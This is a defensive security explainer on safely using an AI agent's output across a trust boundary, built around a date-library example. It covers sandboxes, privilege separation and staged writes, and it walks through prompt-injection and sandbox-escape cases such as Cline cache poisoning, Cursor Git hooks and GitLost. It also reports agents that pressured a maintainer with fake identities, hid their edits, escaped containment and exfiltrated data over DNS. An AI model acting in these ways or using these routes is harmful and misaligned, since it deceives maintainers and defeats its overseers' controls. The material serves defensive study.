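# Passing an untrusted AI model's output across a trust boundary safely

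## What crosses the boundary, and why the output is not trusted

Software increasingly acts on the text that language models produce. When a model works as an agent, running in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, its output becomes commands, messages, database queries and changes to programs. Some of that output will be mistaken, and some may be what an adversary wanted. People who build such systems therefore face the old computer security problem of using a component's output while assuming that an attacker may have chosen it. Their methods range from throwaway machines to machine-checked proofs, and many predate language models.

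For example, a small open-source project might maintain a library for reading dates. A stranger reports on its public issue page that the library crashes on 29 February, and describes how to reproduce the crash. The maintainers let an AI agent fix bugs like this. The agent reads the report, runs the library and edits a few source files to produce a fix, which then has to reach the real code that thousands of other programs download.

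Somewhere along that path, the work passes from a component that a stranger can influence to one that can change what everybody downloads. That point is the trust boundary. The handoff is everything that crosses it in one exchange. The privileged component is the program, model or person on the far side that can act on the handoff. Here, it is whatever has write access to the project's repository.

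A sink is the place where an output takes effect, and the same text can be harmless in one sink and dangerous in another. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a security foundation's list of risks in language-model applications, covers the common sinks. Unchecked output can run as a command in a system shell or as a script in a browser. It can also change what a database query does or, when used in a file path, reach files outside the intended folder. OWASP advises treating the model "as any other user", which means validating what it sends.

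A bad output must pass through several steps before it does damage. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining security controls around agents, separates the proposal (the model emits a candidate action) from the admission (a control authorises it) and the effect (a sink commits a change in the outside world). In the date library example, the agent proposes a patch, a merge admits it, and the next release puts it on other people's machines. If the agent proposes a malicious patch and nobody merges it, the model has failed but the system has not.

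### How a bug report can steer the agent

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions instead of doing its task. The stranger's report could include instructions for the agent to copy out the project's credentials or weaken a check in an unrelated file. An attack on the coding tool Cline began with text on the same kind of public page.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) groups prompt injection with other flaws in which one channel carries both commands and data. SQL injection, where text typed into a web form changes a database query, is another such flaw. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before any user text is added. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural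 language has no grammar that would let a parser do this, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers can still train a model to treat trusted and untrusted input differently. *SecPO* (2026), one such training method, assumes that the agent knows which parts of its input are trusted and should ignore instructions in the rest. A bug report doesn't fit this assumption well, because "run the library with this date" is an instruction from an untrusted stranger that the agent should follow.

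Training helps, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how often injections succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in coding environments. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some cases are evidently harder to attack than others. The rates for repeated attempts matter because a public issue page lets an attacker try more than once.

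### Privilege separation

If nobody can make the component that reads hostile text reliable, designers can still limit what it is able to do. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) did this for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, by splitting it into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic, which is where an attacker would get in. When it needs an operation that requires special rights, it sends a request to a privileged process called the monitor. The monitor carries out the request if it is allowed at that stage of the login, and shuts down if it is not.

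This is privilege separation. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gains only what the monitor would have granted that process anyway. That can still be a lot, so the design of the interface matters, and Provos and colleagues warn that the interface can itself be attacked. Their monitor, for instance, returns signatures on request but never hands over the private signing key.

Where to divide a system is a matter of judgement. Course notes from MIT CSAIL list several options, including by user, by how buggy a part is likely to be, by exposure to direct attack and by inherent privilege. For the date library, exposure and privilege both suggest separating the part that reads the report from the part that can write to the repository.

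### The misled model and the hostile model

So far the agent has been honest but deceived by an outsider, as most work on prompt injection assumes. "The model need not be malicious," write Alpay and Alpay (2026) in *AgentSecBench*, a test suite for agents. Their attacker writes documents and tool results but cannot touch the model's parameters or the software around it. This threat model is called the misled model here. The other is the hostile model, which pursues a wrong goal of its own without an attacker's prompting. That goal might come from flawed training, from tampering, or from pursuing an assigned task with no regard for anything else.

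There is now some evidence for the hostile case. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

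The conditions were unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI cannot say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But the agent's beliefs hardly matter to a maintainer deciding whether to merge, since the malicious code would have worked the same way. In a separate incident that Anthropic reviewed, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Across the incidents in that review, Anthropic found two recurring faults in its models, recklessness and a tendency to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, both of which can occur without an attacker.

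A defence with a proof against the misled model can assume the hostile one away. Alpay and Alpay supply a clear case. Suppose a filter removes a forbidden string, such as the name of an action the agent must not take, from everything the model reads. They prove that the string then appears in the output with probability at most δ, where δ is the chance that the model invents it unaided. Let q be the probability that the filter misses the string, and r the probability that a check on the output side misses a violation. The risk that the forbidden action goes ahead is then at most

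r × (q + (1 − q)δ).

With a misled model, δ may be tiny, and a good filter provides most of the protection. A hostile model can supply the string itself, so δ could be 1. The bracket then equals 1 whatever the value of q, and the bound becomes r. The filter no longer affects the bound, so only the output check provides protection, and a hostile model that can guess what the check misses will also raise r.

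*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never follows untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if the reference agent also has every leak it has. The paper's main theorem, which has been checked by computer, is that any plan is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem covers an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

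The theorem needs a trusted planner that fixes the plan beforehand, a trusted interpreter that runs it, and a monitor that no tool call can bypass. Each injection must be a single call, and the model must obey injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol explicitly excludes a model that decides when to obey based on a secret or the monitor's responses. The formal agent can depart from its plan only by following an item it has already read, so it cannot misbehave before its first untrusted read. A hostile model could act in that period, while it still has all its tools.

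Some designs rely less on the model. *Trident* (2026), an architecture with three language models, trusts none of them and states every guarantee as a property of its monitor. This holds up better against a hostile model, since a forbidden call stays forbidden regardless of who intended it. But *Trident* counts an attack as successful when the agent makes calls outside the permissions that the user intended, or grants itself new ones. The agent in the example has permission to edit the date library, so adding a backdoor there would not count as a successful attack.

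*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls for security arguments that hold whether a prohibited action comes from manipulation, error or a misaligned goal. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor itself. An untrusted model is one whose output the rest of the system handles as if an adversary might have chosen it. This removes the need to determine whether the agent was misled or hostile, which is often impossible to tell from a patch. The drawback is that the security argument cannot rely on input filters or careful training, although both can make bad outputs rarer.

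### Leaks and influence

Confidentiality concerns what leaks out, such as the project's credentials ending up in a public comment, while integrity concerns what gets influenced, such as the code in the next release. A defence may protect one and neglect the other. Dongol's theorem covers only leaks, so it would not cover an injection that planted a flaw in the date library without disclosing anything. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven systems that enforce rules outside the model and found roughly the reverse, with most controlling actions well but handling leaks and side channels poorly.

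*Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, points out that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading any. Keeping credentials away from the agent therefore removes a large part of the confidentiality problem. The integrity problem remains, because the agent's purpose is to produce a patch that goes into the code.

Kenneth Biba formulated the classic rule for integrity in the 1970s. In its strict form, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own level or modify data of higher integrity. A more lenient version lets the program read low-integrity data but then lowers the program to that data's level, so it can no longer modify anything above that level. If this version were applied literally to the date library, the agent would drop to the stranger's level as soon as it opened the bug report, and no fix it wrote could reach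 the code.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described how untrusted data could become trusted in commercial record-keeping. The data must pass through a procedure that either converts it into valid data or rejects it, and someone must have certified that the procedure behaves correctly on every possible input. Security researchers now call this kind of controlled change from untrusted to trusted "endorsement". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that signatures and other proofs of origin show where data came from, but not whether it is safe.

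### Counting choices in bits

The difficulty of certifying such a procedure depends a good deal on how many different handoffs are possible. This is measured in bits, and a choice among k equally available options carries log₂(k) of them. If the agent may only answer whether the reported bug is real, it sends one bit. Picking one of eight labels takes three bits, and pointing to one line in a thousand-line file takes about ten. Bits from separate choices add up, so a yes-or-no answer together with one of the eight labels has sixteen possible combinations and carries four bits. A 200-character message written freely in an alphabet of 64 characters carries 1,200 bits.

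When some of the k options are more likely than others, a message carries less than log₂(k) bits on average. But a hostile model can use the options in any proportion, so the safe estimate is the maximum, called the channel capacity. This capacity includes covert channels, which are features of the output that can carry information although nobody intended them to, such as the choice between two equally good variable names.

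Letting only a few of the model's answers cross the boundary limits leaks better than it limits other harm. The model needs at least 128 yes-or-no answers to leak a random 128-bit key, but it can approve a malicious release with one.

The agent's work on the date library could cross the boundary in any of these forms:

| Handoff | In the example | Who or what consumes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
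| Typed value | "Bug confirmed: yes", or a severity from 1 to 5 | A program that branches on the value | The value is valid but false, and the program acts on it |
| Free text | An explanation of the fix | A maintainer, a browser or another model | The text persuades the maintainer, runs as markup in the browser, or injects instructions into the other model |
| Patch | The changed lines of source code | A reviewer, then the build system | The code passes its tests and contains a deliberate flaw, or alters the build itself |
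| File tree | The agent's whole working folder | Editors, version control and build tools | Tools run configuration files or scripts that nobody reviewed |
| Proof | A formal argument that the fix handles every date | A proof checker, and a person who reads the statement | The proof is valid for a statement other than the one the project needed, or exploits a fault in the checker |
| Training data | A record of the agent's work on the bug | A training run for a later model | The later model acquires a trait that no reader could see in the record |

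## Disposable environments and the state that outlives them

To fix the date bug, the agent has to run the library the way a stranger described, and it will probably install packages and write scratch files. A disposable environment gives it a real or simulated machine that exists only for that task. Afterwards, the operator keeps the handoff and deletes everything else. Engineers also call this environment an ephemeral sandbox. A sandbox is any environment that restricts what the software inside it can reach.

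### A fresh run, step by step

GitHub's *Under the hood* describes one such design for running agents on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs on a repository. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain, so an agent could read the credentials of every other program in the job. The design assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

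A fresh run starts from a known image, which is a stored copy of an operating system with the tools the task needs. If yesterday's bug report led the agent to replace the compiler or leave a program running, neither change carries over to today's run. This protection depends on the image being clean, so the next version of the image should not be built from anything an agent can write to.

The operator then attaches the inputs as read-only. The agent can copy the library's source and edit the copy, but it can't change the original, so any change it proposes has to appear in the handoff. GitHub attaches the host machine's whole file system this way so the agent can use the compilers and scripts already installed there. It then places empty temporary folders over selected paths to limit what the agent can find and where it can write. This is a compromise, because giving the agent a separate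 set of tools would duplicate set-up work and need more network access.

Secrets stay outside the environment because an agent with a command shell can search configuration files, login keys and logs for credentials, then upload them or encode them in a public comment. But the agent needs its language model, and the model's provider requires a key with each request. GitHub keeps that key in a separate container (an isolated compartment on the same machine) and routes the agent's requests through that container. A misled agent can still run up a bill, but it can't take the key and use it later.

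Limits on network access stop the agent from sending out what it has read, and from fetching more instructions or attack tools. GitHub's agent reaches the internet only through a firewall with a list of permitted destinations. The agent could still leak data through any destination on the list, since a site that accepts uploads of bug fixes can also receive secrets.

When the agent has finished, a program outside the environment collects the files that the operator named in advance. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft for the same system, requires the agent's requests to be passed as files through the platform's storage, not through shared folders, environment variables or network connections. A separate job with write access then checks the requests and carries them out. If someone cancels the run during the upload, that job must not act on the partial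 upload.

Last, the operator destroys the environment, along with any background processes, altered tools and files that the agent left for later. GitHub keeps logs from the firewall and the other components around the agent, because investigators would otherwise have little evidence. These logs can contain text that the agent chose, so they are also untrusted output.

These steps leave the reviewer with only the patch to worry about, provided the agent could write nowhere else. In practice, it can often write to caches, shared services and the developer's own project folder, which tend to lie outside the part that gets deleted. The steps also don't make the handoff itself safe, because a patch from a clean environment can still contain a backdoor.

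### The Cline case

The coding tool Cline is open source and had reported five million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to give a first response to new reports on its public issue page. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

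The maintainers had restricted the agent's rights over the repository, and the only secret it could reach directly was the key for its language model. But the agent's job shared a cache with the jobs that released the software. A cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. On GitHub Actions, any job on a repository's main branch could write to that branch's cache, even if the job wasn't set up to use caching. Every night another job, which held the publishing credentials, restored packages from the cache while it built and published a preview version of Cline.

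In cache poisoning, an attacker puts bad data into such a store for a more trusted job to pick up. Jobs on GitHub Actions can't overwrite an existing entry, but in November 2025 GitHub changed how it discards old entries, which made them much easier to displace. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could therefore plant code for the nightly job to run, and that code could copy the credentials. The preview credentials also worked for publishing the real product, because two editor marketplaces tie such credentials to the publisher rather than the product, and on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, the preview and the real version were the same package. Destroying the issue agent's machine after each run would have made no difference, because the cache was stored elsewhere.

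Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried to reach the company three more times, and published the findings on 9 February. That day, Cline removed the agent, removed the cache from its publishing jobs and began replacing its credentials. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all earlier tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

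Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February someone used the exposed one to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to the advisory, which GitLab reproduces as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless open-source package, though the same kind of instruction could have installed any package. Cline released a clean version and withdrew the bad one after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that the bad version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected, according to The Hacker News (2026).

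This account of how the token leaked is not fully confirmed. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and the agent obeyed the planted instruction in every attempt. The later steps follow from Cline's configuration files and what the cache was known to allow, but Khan never carried them out against Cline.

There is some evidence that someone other than Khan poisoned the cache. Several nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a pattern that Khan's own publicly available cache-poisoning tool leaves behind, which makes poisoning likely. How the attacker got in is less clear. Khan calls the issue agent the most obvious route but also says that the entry point is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly"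 used the agent and the cache. Cline has confirmed that an exposed token stayed valid and that someone published with it.

The token is also an example of state that outlives its environment. It still worked eight days after Cline had removed the agent and taken the cache out of its publishing jobs. Cline's normal release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with an npm token can bypass that process. Cline has since stopped using long-lived tokens for npm, and its release jobs now authenticate to the registry through GitHub Actions.

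Khan advises against restoring a cache in jobs with publishing credentials, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. Khan also recommends giving an issue agent no shell and no ability to edit files, and publishing previews under a separate identity whose credentials can't release the real product.

### Caches separated by integrity level

A project can run its release job without a cache, but agents often benefit from keeping notes between runs. GitHub's specification allows this through "cache memory", a folder that the system saves at the end of one run and restores at the start of a later one. A dependency cache like Cline's is separate from cache memory and needs its own protection.

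The specification places each run at one of four integrity levels, according to the material its policy lets it work on:

| Level | Material | Levels whose notes the run can read |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Reviewed content that is now in the main branch | Merged |
| Approved | Proposed changes that reviewers have approved | Merged, approved |
| Unapproved | Open proposals without approval | Merged, approved, unapproved |
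| None | Anything, because nobody configured a policy | All four |

The system stores the folder under a name that includes the level and a short hash of the policy, so changing the policy leaves the old data behind. Inside the folder, each level has its own Git branch. Before the agent starts, a script switches to the branch for the run's level and merges in all the higher-level branches, keeping the more trusted content wherever there is a conflict. Afterwards, the script saves the agent's changes to the run's own branch. The agent works with ordinary files and needs no information about this setup.

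In the date library, an agent that reads strangers' bug reports would run at a low level. It could use notes from an agent that had worked only on merged code, but that agent could never use notes from the bug-report agent.

The specification wrongly calls cache poisoning a "Bell-LaPadula write-up violation". The Bell-LaPadula model is designed to protect secrets. In its standard form, a program may not read data above its own level or write data below it, but it may write data above it. If GitHub applied those rules to trust levels, a low-trust run could write to a high-trust run's cache, which is what cache poisoning requires. The specification's detailed requirements follow the Biba model, which forbids such writes, so an engineer who worked from the label instead would allow the attack that the requirements are meant to prevent. The specification also uses "read-down" for reading more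 trusted data, which is reading up in Biba's terms.

The arrangements for older caches also weaken the separation. If a run finds no cache under its own level and policy, the draft permits a last search for any name beginning with "memory-", which includes every new cache. A highly trusted run could restore a folder that a less trusted run had saved, and only the branches inside the folder would then keep the data apart. The specification requires a future major version to remove this fallback. It also has the system import old files with no recorded author into the merged branch, which is the most trusted one. Importing them at the lowest level, or discarding them, would be safer.

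This scheme fits a hostile model less well, because its levels describe the material a model reads rather than the model itself. A hostile model that works only on merged code saves its notes at the highest level, where later runs at every level can read them.

### Workspace files that trusted tools execute

On a developer's own computer, there is often no disposable environment. The agent works in the project folder, called the workspace, and a sandbox restricts the commands it runs. The developer's other tools read the same folder without those restrictions. In several sandbox failures reported in 2026, the agent wrote a file in its workspace, which it was allowed to do, and a trusted tool outside the sandbox later executed that file.

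MITRE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor. Git normally keeps its settings in a folder inside the workspace. These can include hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as saving a new version. Cursor did not protect this folder properly, so an agent acting on a prompt injection could add a hook, and Git would run it outside the sandbox the next time the event occurred. The user did not have to click on or approve anything. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-26268, in version 2.5.

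Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found another route in the same editor. Cursor also accepted settings files written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and such a file can name a command to run whenever the agent finishes its turn. The agent could write the file itself. Cursor then ran the command with the user's own rights, without the approval that users expect before a sandboxed agent runs something on their machine. In Cohen's demonstration, the command opened the calculator. The advisory, CVE-2026-48124, lists Cursor Desktop 2.4.37 as affected and 3.0.0 as patched. Claude Code had a flaw of the same class, CVE-2026-25725.

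Developers of these tools could block every dangerous file by name, but the list would be long and probably incomplete. Other articles in Cohen's series cover Git folders with unusual names and a Python environment that the agent could edit and another program then ran. Cohen suggests asking whether something outside the sandbox will later execute a given file.

Cohen argues that the editor should at least ask for approval before running a command that came from the workspace, and should show both the command and the file that supplied it. Running such commands inside the agent's sandbox is a stronger safeguard, since it doesn't depend on a busy developer spotting a bad one.

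Running the agent in a disposable environment and letting only a patch out would remove part of this problem. Git's hooks would stay behind, because Git doesn't treat them as part of the project's content. But an editor's settings file can be an ordinary project file, so a patch can carry it across.

### Containment at OpenAI

Some AI models can now break out of environments that would contain ordinary software. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

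Artifactory, a shared service that supplied software packages to OpenAI's research machines, played much the same part as the cache did at Cline. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but all of them could reach it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the agents wrote files there and used the service as a message board. Deleting each agent's environment would not have deleted these messages. The agents later exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

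OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that by August it had begun to remove shared services that might be vulnerable. It also required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and for any software that an attacker could compromise through the model output it processes. In any organization, the program that opens a handoff is exposed to whatever the model put there, so it may need its own sandbox.

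Another leak followed on 20 September. An agent in training was working on a search task in an environment that should have had no internet access, but it found a DNS misconfiguration and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS translates names such as example.org into network addresses. It can carry messages because a lookup may have to go to an outside server, and the name being looked up can include text the sender chose. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

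OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the resulting arrangement, in which frontier models now train without any connection to the live internet. A sandbox limits the files, tools and network connections a model can use, and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates each job from the hardware beneath it. A further barrier cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. An agent that escapes its sandbox should still be inside a virtual machine with no route to the internet.

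OpenAI admits that more capable models might still break through these barriers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). OpenAI therefore has its strongest models continually attack the barriers by trying to reach the internet, leave the sandbox or contact other isolated agents. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that these tests had already found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI found these problems itself, which is encouraging, but they show that even deliberately strengthened barriers had weaknesses.

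OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central off switch that the company built for cases where containment fails. The system tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a working stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the output also stops.

The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they exclude the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do. In September the alert came fairly quickly, and most of the delay came after it. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a person in that case. An agent that leaks information through an unmonitored channel would not trigger the stop.

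These barriers also apply only while a model is in research. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use the model for real work, and it can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and at this stage it relies more on the model's training, on monitoring, and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. By default, employees who use its coding agent must also run a tool that checks potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user.

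## Staging writes so that the model requests and another component acts

A disposable environment stops the date library's agent from changing anything outside it, but the maintainers still want the agent to file issues, answer bug reports and propose fixes. They can let the agent write down its requests, which a different program with the necessary permissions carries out later. This is usually called staged writes or deferred execution.

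Staging writes is privilege separation with a delay. The OpenSSH monitor answers requests while the unprivileged process is still running, but in GitHub Agentic Workflows, probably the most fully documented public system of this type, no write happens until the agent has ended. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes an agent job that has read-only permissions and records its requested writes in a file, which separate jobs with write permissions then process. Even a fully compromised agent therefore can't change the repository directly, whether the model is hostile or misled.

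The detailed rules are in the Safe Outputs specification, the same draft that sets out the separated caches. GitHub issued fifteen versions of it between 7 August and 1 October 2026, many of them to tighten security.

### One request, from the agent to GitHub

Suppose the agent is fixing the leap-day crash and notices a similar mistake in the function that numbers weeks. It wants to open a separate issue, so it calls a tool named `create_issue`. A small server running alongside the agent adds one line to a file:

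```
{"type":"create_issue","title":"Week numbers wrong after 29 February","body":"The week counter skips a day in leap years.","labels":["bug"],"temporary_id":"aw_week1"}
```

When the agent finishes, GitHub's platform stores the file. A threat-detection job examines it, and then a privileged job downloads it and acts on it. That job might have permission to write issues but not to change code, because GitHub requires each job to hold only the permissions its operations need.

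The request passes through seven stages in a fixed order. A failure in any of the first six prevents the last one.

| Stage | What it checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Schema | The request has a title and a body, and every field has the right type | The system rejects the request |
| 2. Count limit | The run has not made more requests of this type than the maintainers allow | The system rejects every request of this type |
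| 3. Text sanitising | The text contains nothing that GitHub or a browser might act on, such as a script | The system removes or disarms the dangerous part, and rejects the request if it can't |
| 4. Domain filter | Links and images point to permitted sites | The system replaces the address with a notice and continues |
| 5. Repository allowlist | The issue is going to a repository where the workflow may write | The system rejects the request |
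| 6. Reference resolution | Any parent issue or placeholder refers to something that exists | The system rejects the request |
| 7. API call | GitHub accepts the operation | The system reports an error, after up to three retries if GitHub was limiting traffic |

The domain filter does nothing until the maintainers supply a list of permitted sites. Without filtering, an agent can leak secrets to any site by writing them into a web address, and the site's owner receives them when somebody follows the link.

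One bad request usually doesn't affect the others. The privileged job skips any line it can't parse, issues a warning and processes the rest. A stray character therefore doesn't waste a whole run, but a set of related actions may be only partly completed. The error codes don't reliably identify what went wrong, because the draft gives some of them two meanings. E008, for example, can mean either that the text couldn't be sanitised or that a comment had too many links.

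None of the seven stages requires a person's approval. GitHub has a preview setting, confusingly called "staged mode", that shows the requested operations without carrying them out, but it is off by default. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the reference for people who set up these workflows, warns that some outputs can publish content or merge code automatically. Deferring the operations makes it possible for somebody to review the requests first, but the maintainers have to arrange that review.

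### Where the checks run

The first schema check happens on the agent's side of the trust boundary. The server that records requests checks each one as it arrives and also enforces limits on length and quantity. For instance, if a comment mentions fifteen people and the maximum is ten, the agent gets an error that includes the maximum. The agent can then fix the comment and try again, which it couldn't do if the first check ran after the agent had finished.

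These early checks help an honest agent, but the privileged job can't rely on them. In the May 2026 version of the specification, GitHub described the recording server as running in the same context as the agent. The current version puts the server in its own container, which makes it harder to tamper with. But that container still has write access to the agent's workspace, and GitHub's diagram puts both the server and the agent on the untrusted side. An agent that managed to edit the file directly could add requests that the server had never checked.

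The privileged job therefore has to treat the file as text that an attacker may have written. GitHub requires the job to enforce the same constraints again, partly because the file could have been manipulated directly. The specification's code sample for this job counts and sanitises the requests but doesn't repeat the schema check, so a developer who copied only the sample would leave a gap. Another rule partly closes that gap by requiring the job to drop any field that the schema or configuration doesn't declare.

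Even a declared field can give an agent more authority than the maintainers intended. Until 7 August 2026, any agent could choose an existing comment to update by giving its ID to the tool for posting comments. GitHub removed the ID field, then restored it the same day with restrictions. An agent can now use the field only if the maintainers have let it choose where to comment and a trusted part of the workflow has listed the exact ID.

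GitHub also keeps the privileged job from opening any file that the agent names. An agent may attach a report to an issue by giving the file's path, and if the privileged job opened that path itself, it could end up publishing its own credentials. Instead, the unprivileged server reads the file and copies its contents into the request. The server rejects any path that is a link to another file or lies outside two permitted folders, and it records no request if the read fails.

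The division between the two sides is less clear for code changes. On 23 September 2026, GitHub added a threat called checkout spoofing, in which an agent creates a folder that falsely claims to be a copy of a permitted repository. The remedy is to consult a trusted list of copies before searching the workspace and check the allowlist before sending any code. But the entry describes the recording server as holding the GitHub token and later pushing the code, which is hard to reconcile with the architecture diagram, where that server has no access to GitHub's API. If the server does hold a token that can write, a component on the agent's side has authority that the design is meant to deny it.

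### Targets that the agent doesn't choose

The privileged job can get some values from a source the agent can't influence, which is better than checking the agent's choice. For example, by default it posts a comment on the issue that started the run. If issue 412 started the run, the agent can't comment on issue 413. The agent can choose the issue only if the maintainers have set the target to "any".

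In September 2026, GitHub added explicit rules of this kind for adding labels, removing labels and editing issues. The privileged job takes the issue number from the event that started the run, or from the configuration, and ignores any other number the agent supplies. Similarly, the privileged job works out the size, hash and final name of uploaded files itself.

Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. GitHub numbers issues and discussions separately, so a repository can have an issue 12 and a discussion 12. If issue 12 starts a run in which the agent requests to hide a comment, a privileged job that compares only the number could let the agent hide a comment in the unrelated discussion. The specification therefore requires the item type to match too.

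An agent might have a good reason to write to another repository, for example to report a bug in a package that the date library uses. The security section of the specification forbids such writes unless the maintainers have put the target repository on an allowlist. But under the entry for the global allowlist, an empty list means "no cross-repository restrictions" and the request proceeds. A developer who followed that entry would build a system that allows these writes by default.

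A list for one type of operation replaces the global list instead of narrowing it, which maintainers may not expect. If the global list contains repositories A and B and the list for issues contains only C, the agent can open issues in C. Removing a repository from the global list therefore doesn't necessarily stop all writes to it. GitHub's own permission system is a more dependable limit, since a credential that covers only the date library can't write anywhere else, whatever the lists contain.

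### What a count limit bounds

By default, an agent can create one issue and post one comment per run. The privileged job enforces this by counting requests, without interpreting their content. The limit therefore works as well against new prompt injections as against known ones, but it doesn't distinguish useful issues from malicious ones.

If a run exceeds the limit for one type, the privileged job rejects all requests of that type, not just the extra ones. GitHub's reason is that carrying out some of them could leave things in an inconsistent state. Each type has its own limit, and so does each run. If *mᵢ* is the limit for type *i* and *R* is the number of runs, the total number of operations is at most

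R × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

The maintainers set how many posts of each type a run may create, but on a public project strangers may control the number of runs. If each bug report starts a run that may create one issue and one comment, 200 fake reports could produce 400 posts. The maintainers would need a separate limit on who can start a run, or how often.

A single operation can also have several effects. A run can make up to five calls to add labels, but each call can add ten, so one run can add fifty labels. If the maintainers have turned on an option that closes outdated issues, creating one new issue can close up to ten old ones from the same workflow. Starting another workflow counts as one operation, regardless of what that workflow then does.

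Count limits work best when each operation can do only a little harm. They can reduce many spam posts to one, which a maintainer can delete in seconds. They offer much less protection when a single operation can do serious harm, as with merging a malicious patch. They also do little to limit how much information gets out, because the body of one issue can be 65,000 characters long, which is enough to carry 390,000 bits in an alphabet of 64 characters.

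### Harmful content in a valid request

GitHub lists the risks that remain after these checks. An agent may leak a secret in a format that the scanners don't recognise, or use a lot of resources while staying within its limits. Maintainers may put the wrong repository on an allowlist, and anyone who takes over the source repository can rewrite the workflow. GitHub also excludes covert channels from its threat model, so the design isn't guaranteed to stop an agent from hiding information in its choice of words.

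The most important remaining risk is what GitHub calls "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" within the configured limits. The date library's agent might post a polite comment that recommends a malicious package as a temporary fix for the crash. The comment would have the right form, go to the right issue and need no link. GitHub suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, but these may catch the comment only after people have installed the package.

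In July 2026 the security company Noma reported a flaw, named GitLost, with the same basic problem. An attacker hid instructions in a public issue, and the agent then revealed confidential information in a public comment, as described in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). The agent in the demonstration could read a private repository and post in public. The attacker needed no authentication, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*.

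A leak like this can pass all seven stages as a single well-formed comment on the issue that started the run, with no links and no recognisable password. Staging limits what the agent can write and where, but this harm comes from what the agent was able to read.

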